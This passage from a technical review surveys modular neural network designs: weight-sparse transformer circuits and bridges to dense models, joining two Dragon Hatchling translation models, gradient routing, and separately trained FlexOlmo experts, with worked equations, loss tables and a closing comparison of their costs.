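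Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models may use a similar method. A builder who reused this part would know to limit list length or replace the average with a count.

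### Sparse circuits as parts

Gao and colleagues isolated circuits but did not join them or copy them into other models. Sparsity should help with copying, though, because it rules out most rotations of the stream. For example, a neuron that reads only the second of four dimensions might have weights (0, 5, 0, 0). Rotating the first two dimensions by 45 degrees could change these to about (3.5, 3.5, 0, 0), doubling the number of nonzero weights. A general rotation of all the dimensions would make almost every zero weight nonzero.

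Reordering the dimensions or reversing their signs preserves the zeros. Researchers might therefore be able to align two sparse models by matching dimensions one by one instead of fitting a full rotation. This would work only if both models had learned the same features, which sparsity does not guarantee. The quotation-mark circuit would be a good first test because it is small and the models and circuits have been released.

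Parts of a sparse model can still serve several functions. Some nodes in the quotation-mark circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data, but others did not. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that for more complex tasks, sparse models still spread concepts across nodes that also do other things, although much less than dense models do.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights in a sparse coding model, a pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m as another dense comparison. The researchers could individually explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models, but found nothing comparable in the dense models. They caution that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so an explanation based on one kind of text may be incomplete.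 This matters for reuse because the new model may use the weight on other kinds of text.

### The price of sparsity

Making a model sparser without making it larger gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Gao and colleagues found that a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has both smaller circuits and better predictions. However, they have not managed to keep circuits this simple in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights.

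Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest at multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks but only about 60 trillion on its other processing units, which are better suited to scattered weights. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues conclude that models with this kind of sparsity cannot become as efficient as dense ones.

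### Bridges to a dense model

Because dense models need much less compute, Gao and colleagues also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with bridges, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations to the sparse model's format and a decoder that converts them back.

The training rewards accurate conversion between the two models and good predictions from the sparse model. It also rewards hybrids, which start in one model and cross a bridge to finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions. A hybrid resembles a stitched model, except that the sparse model is trained to fit the dense one instead of staying frozen.

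The researchers used the bridges to control the dense model through the sparse one. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then moved one channel in the sparse model towards the value it would have for a single quotation mark. When they passed this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that detects lines ending in a colon, and the dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

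These results, which the researchers call preliminary, come from four-layer models and two tasks. They show that a signal in the sparse model can have a similar meaning in the dense one, but not that the dense model contains the same small circuit. The dense model could compute the signal in a more tangled way and still respond to the change. The bridges also transfer activations, not weights, so a builder would have to run part of the sparse model to use its circuits.

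### Joining two models neuron by neuron

Some architectures make it easy to add neurons. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) introduces a language model that stores almost all its parameters in three matrices, which link a large set of neurons to a much smaller hidden vector. The model can be enlarged by adding neurons alone, so the researchers tried to build a larger one by putting two smaller models side by side.

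They first trained a model with 24,576 neurons and 19 million parameters to translate between English and Spanish. They then trained one copy of it on English and French and another on English and Portuguese. To merge the two copies, they concatenated every matrix that has a neuron dimension and averaged the remaining weights, such as the token embeddings. The merged model had 49,152 neurons and 38 million parameters.

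In each original model, a matrix E compresses the neurons' activity z into a hidden vector of 256 numbers, and a matrix D expands it again. Leaving out attention, the neurons' next activity is:

z′ = ReLU(DEz)

In the joined model, the hidden vector is the sum of what the two sets of neurons write:

Ez = E₁z₁ + E₂z₂

Both sets then take this sum as input, so the French neurons also receive the Portuguese neurons' output, and vice versa. This works because both models started from the same Spanish model and probably still use similar coordinates for the hidden vector. Concatenation avoids the need to match neurons between the models, but it still requires a common hidden space.

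The researchers tested every model on all three language pairs without any training after the merge. The table gives prediction losses, where lower is better.

| Translation | Spanish model | French model | Portuguese model | Joined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| French to English | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Portuguese to English | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
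| English to Spanish | 0.35 | 2.57 | 1.79 | 1.45 |
| English to French | 2.21 | 0.31 | 2.20 | 0.77 |
| English to Portuguese | 2.27 | 2.54 | 0.33 | 0.86 |

The joined model translated into English almost as well as the specialists. A model that predicted English text without using the source sentence would have a loss of about 0.65. The French specialist improved on this by 0.29 and the joined model by 0.25, so the joined model kept about 86% of the specialist's improvement.

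Translating from English went much worse. The joined model's losses were more than twice those of the French and Portuguese specialists, and its output mixed the languages, as in "C'está uma declaração clare", an attempt at French. Both sets of neurons can help to understand a sentence and write it in English, but when the target is French, the Portuguese neurons still make Portuguese words more likely. Averaging the output weights might also contribute to the mixing.

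The researchers report that a small amount of training on all the language pairs restored the model's Spanish, French and Portuguese, but they give no losses for this stage. The need for this training suggests that putting two sets of neurons in one model is not enough to combine their abilities. The model also has to learn which set should control the output, which the specialists' separate training did not require.

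Without those losses, it is hard to know how much the merge saved. A useful control would be to train the Spanish model on French and Portuguese together for the same short time. If it did nearly as well, most of the joined model's final ability would come from the extra training. Another would be to average all the weights of the two specialists, which would show whether keeping their neurons separate helps.

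*The Dragon Hatchling* also reports that the networks become modular during training. Modularity, a measure from network science, is high if neurons form groups with more strong connections inside them than chance would produce. Such groups might be good candidates for reuse, but modularity does not show what a group does or whether it would work without the others.

### Choosing where a model learns

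Another option is to decide in advance which weights will learn from which data. Training normally uses each example to calculate a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the loss. The method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) multiplies parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the example. In most of its applications, the mask contains only ones, which let the gradient through, and zeros, which block it.

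The mask affects learning without changing the model's output. If h is the output of some region of the network and m is its mask value, the model replaces h with:

h′ = m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

The stop function returns h unchanged but blocks the gradient. Suppose h is 2 and the gradient arriving at h′ is 0.5:

| Mask value | Value passed forward | Gradient passed back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
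| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

An engineer could use this to build a removable part. For example, they might label all the chemistry text in the training data and let it update only 100 chosen neurons in each MLP block. If chemistry text were the only source of some fact, the model could learn that fact only in those neurons. The engineer would then know where the part was without searching for a circuit.

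This controls where the model learns from labelled text, but it doesn't fully control where the model stores an ability. Unlabelled text may also contain chemistry, and the rest of the model can learn from it. Unless the engineer also blocks other text from updating the chosen neurons, those neurons will learn things unrelated to chemistry. Because the mask doesn't change the forward pass, other components can also come to rely on the chosen neurons whenever those neurons are active.

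The chosen neurons would therefore need the same specificity test that Li and Subramani applied to circuits. The model should also not recover chemistry from a few examples after the neurons are ablated. Even if the neurons passed, gradient routing would not make them portable, because it fixes their location but not the format in which they read and write. They could still depend on the coordinates of the model they were trained in.

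### Experts trained apart

Training a model's parts in separate runs can also keep them separate. *FlexOlmo* (2025) does this with a mixture-of-experts model, where a small network called the router picks which experts to use. The design lets several organisations contribute to one model while each trains on its own data.

The researchers first trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens of public text. Each data owner then trains a copy of it on 50 billion tokens of private data, 5% as many as the public model used. The researchers tested this with seven simulated private collections. The assembled model has eight experts and uses four of them for each token.

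It has 37 billion parameters in total, of which 20 billion are active at once. If S is the number of parameters that every token uses and E is the size of an expert, then:

S + 8E = 37 billion

S + 4E = 20 billion

This gives about 4.25 billion parameters for each expert and 3 billion for the shared parts. A data owner therefore contributes more than half of a 7-billion-parameter model, and the shared parts connect that contribution to the others.

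After assembling the experts, the researchers can train the router on 5 billion tokens, but this step is optional, and they also tested a version without it. So in principle, an owner could add or withdraw an expert without another round of joint training. As in Branch-Train-Stitch, this depends on a common starting point.

Separate training data does not guarantee separate functions. Every expert starts as a copy of the public model, so it probably keeps many of the same general abilities. The model might write simple programs almost as well without the code expert, because the other experts can write them too. Removing the code expert might also make the model worse at mathematics, if the router had been sending mathematical text to that expert. Testing the model on every subject after removing each expert would show how closely the experts correspond to separate abilities.

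### How the designs compare

| Design | Size of a part | What keeps the interface stable | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled programs | One attention head or MLP block | The compiler reserves dimensions for each variable | A wide stream, and every function needs a program |
| Weight-sparse models | As few as 9 edges | Each part has few connections, but researchers must find them | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
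| Joined neurons | A whole model of 19 million parameters | Both models come from one ancestor | Mixed output until further training |
| Gradient routing | Any region the engineer chooses | Nothing | Labels for the training data |
| Separately trained experts | About 4.25 billion parameters | Shared parts and a common ancestor | 50 billion training tokens per expert |

The designs with the smallest parts are the hardest to scale. A person can read the whole circuit for closing a string, but training a large model in that form would take far too much compute. An expert in *FlexOlmo* works with ordinary large-scale training, but it has hundreds of millions of times as many parameters as that circuit has edges, and nobody could list everything it does.

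Starting from the same model is the easiest way to get a shared interface, but everyone who supplies parts must then use that model, and they may have to retrain their parts when it is updated. Further training can also make the copies less compatible. The French and Portuguese models' internal signals were still compatible after 1.2 billion tokens of separate training, but the experiment does not show how much longer this would have lasted.

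Some of these methods could work together. An engineer could start with a shared model, reserve a few dimensions of its stream for named signals, and use gradient routing to train each new function into its own set of sparse weights. Only the new parts would have to be sparse, so this would take much less extra computation than a fully sparse model. It would be hard to keep the rest of the model from using the reserved dimensions for something else, as happened to the sorting program's format when training was free to change it.
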